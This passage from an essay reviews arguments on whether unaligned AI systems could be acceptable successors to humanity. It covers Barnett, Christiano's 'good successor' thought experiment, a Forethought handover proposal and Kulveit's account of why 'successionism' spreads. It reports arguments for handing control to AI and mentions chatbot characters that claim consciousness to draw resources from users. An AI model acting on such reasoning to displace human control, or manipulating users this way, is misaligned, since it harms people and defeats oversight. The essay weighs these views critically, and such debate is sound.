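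Barnett thinks the objection that unaligned systems might not be conscious assumes too much. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved more than once and may not be rare. A mind could also enjoy achieving a goal that seems pointless to others, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between wanting a luxury watch and wanting to make another paper clip. He also expects systems that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if developers fail to align them.

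Barnett rejects another moral view, which gives special weight to the survival of the human species. A person who held it might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, even though billions of people would die, to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He finds it more attractive to give priority to people who are alive now or will be soon. On this view, alignment is clearly worthwhile because people do not want AI to kill them, but a long pause in AI progress would deprive them of a great deal. Despite his sympathy for AI, Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die.

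The first step of Barnett's argument has a weakness. Even if unaligned systems were conscious, they might create far less wellbeing than systems that were trying to create it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that if nobody aims for valuable experiences, there will probably be very few of them compared with what was possible. Barnett answers that most people aren't aiming for them either, since few are total utilitarians and most spend their money on themselves and their families.

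Christiano also questioned the comparison with children, in a passage that Barnett quotes. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems with corporations. Optimists picture automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, but he can equally picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and pursuing its own strange kind of profit. Corporations also inherit a good deal of human culture, and few people would want to be replaced by them.

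That passage comes from a 2018 essay in which Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be a good successor. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* explains his distinction between two reasons to value an AI system. One is that it can suffer or flourish, so people should treat it well. The other is that the world would be better if the system got what it wanted. A being might deserve kind treatment without being fit to run the universe. Hanson's word "indulge" covers both reasons, but the second requires much more than the first.

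Christiano imagined people running simulations of Earth until one evolved a civilisation almost as advanced as ours. They would test whether it was "nice", meaning willing to hand its own world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If it passed, they would give it control of our world. This policy is a version of the golden rule. Civilisations that followed it would give one another a second chance, and the people running the test might be inside someone else's simulation. The policy has to be selective, because a civilisation that handed its world to any simulated civilisation would in effect be choosing its successor at random.

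These successors would have learned nothing from human culture. They might still be descendants under Hanson's loose definition, since people caused them to exist and they might resemble people, but they would fail Sperber's test of copying. Christiano would trust them because they would cooperate. *Philosophical Cyborg* points out that "nice" is hard to define, that the simulated people might pretend to be nice, and that they might suffer during the simulation. Christiano would prefer aligned AI even if he knew how to build a good unaligned successor, because aligned AI would leave people more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He treats the unaligned successor as a possible second-best plan.

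An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, defends handing over control to AI systems that would pursue what is really good. It responds to the worry that the results would be alien to human values by arguing that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway. It also argues that the future is likely to be poor in many ways by default, so a handover only has to be better than that. The essay proposes a compromise in which present human values govern the nearby part of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. This would at least allow for AI successors without requiring the end of humanity.

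A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession* makes a similar point about forests. The reader would be delighted if a superb new kind of forest existed somewhere, and would let it replace some poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Someone could likewise welcome AI systems as an addition to the world but oppose them as a replacement for humanity.

Two imaginary successors help separate descent from the other grounds. One is an AI system that learned everything from human writing but isn't conscious. The other is a conscious alien civilisation that has never had contact with people.

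| Ground for accepting a successor | Unconscious AI that learned from people | Conscious aliens with no link to people |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Yes | No |
| Consciousness | No | Yes |
| Satisfied preferences | Yes, if it has preferences | Yes |
| Superior ability and moral worth | Only if moral worth doesn't require consciousness | Only if they surpass people |
| Willingness to share control | Only if it would share | Only if they would share |

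Someone who would choose the aliens doesn't think that descent matters most. Descent might still break ties between otherwise equally good successors, just as people may prefer to leave a family house to a cousin over an equally deserving stranger.

### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who was also lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies the theory of cultural evolution to the belief in AI successors. He uses "successionism" for ideologies in which AI's replacement of humanity is desirable, heroic or inevitable. He asks why such ideologies might spread and leaves aside whether they are true.

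He answers that they relieve tension. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may make them obsolete, dread extinction, or want to be on the winning side. Many have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. These feelings and beliefs are hard to reconcile, and a story in which AI developers are heroes and the future will be good without us makes it easier.

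Kulveit thinks that people build such stories by recombining ideas already in circulation, and that the combinations that relieve the most tension spread furthest. These ideas include contempt for human failings, concern for the rights of other minds and the belief that progress can't be stopped. Another is the idea that AI systems are our children, for which he quotes Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Hanson's argument is similar.

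Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread these ideas too. Unmoderated chatbot characters that claim to be conscious or arouse protective feelings may get more attention and resources from users. Companies, by contrast, train their products to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He is unsure of the overall effect. If people do respond to such characters, they would be responding to cues like those that work on the reed warbler.

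Kulveit acknowledges that developers can relieve the tension in other ways, such as by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AI first. He considers successionism a less common response. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, long before human-level AI seemed close, so pressure from recent progress can't explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why more people find it attractive now.

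Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his account of its spread doesn't show this, because people can believe something for comfort and still be right. If comfort fully explains successionism's popularity, the view would be just as popular whether it was true or false, so its popularity isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought it 20% likely to be true before learning that it was popular should still think so afterwards. If good arguments also help a view spread, its popularity counts slightly in its favour. Suppose successionism had a 60% chance of becoming popular if true and a 40% chance if false. Learning that it was popular would then raise the 20% to about 27%.

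The same explanation could apply to Kulveit's side. The belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting, and a writer can gain followers by saying so. Knowing that any belief relieves tension is a good reason to check the arguments for it more carefully.

Kulveit gives some direct arguments in an appendix. He argues that people are far from the limits of how wise they could become, alone or together, so they should improve first and leave any decision about a handover to a wiser humanity. He also says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then act as if this justified whatever kind is likely to happen by default. And because nobody yet understands consciousness or value very well, he argues, replacing humanity could permanently destroy something important. Hanson could accept much of this and still say that waiting has a downside,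 because he expects present civilisation to decline. But his doubts about present culture are also a reason not to trust it with an irreversible decision.

Kulveit also says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that AI could therefore replace humanity only by force or trickery. This is plausible, but he cites no survey. Barnett mentions polls of his own Twitter followers, who are not a representative sample of the public. A general question about whether people fear AI wouldn't be enough to support Kulveit's claim either, because someone might fear a violent takeover and still accept a gradual, peaceful succession.

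A better survey would ask a representative sample about particular futures. Some respondents could read about happy, conscious AI systems that had learned everything from human culture, and others about equally happy, conscious systems that had learned nothing from it. If both groups were equally willing to let the systems succeed humanity, descent would not be influencing their answers. Researchers could then describe the systems as unconscious, or say that people survive alongside them, and see which change affected the answers most.
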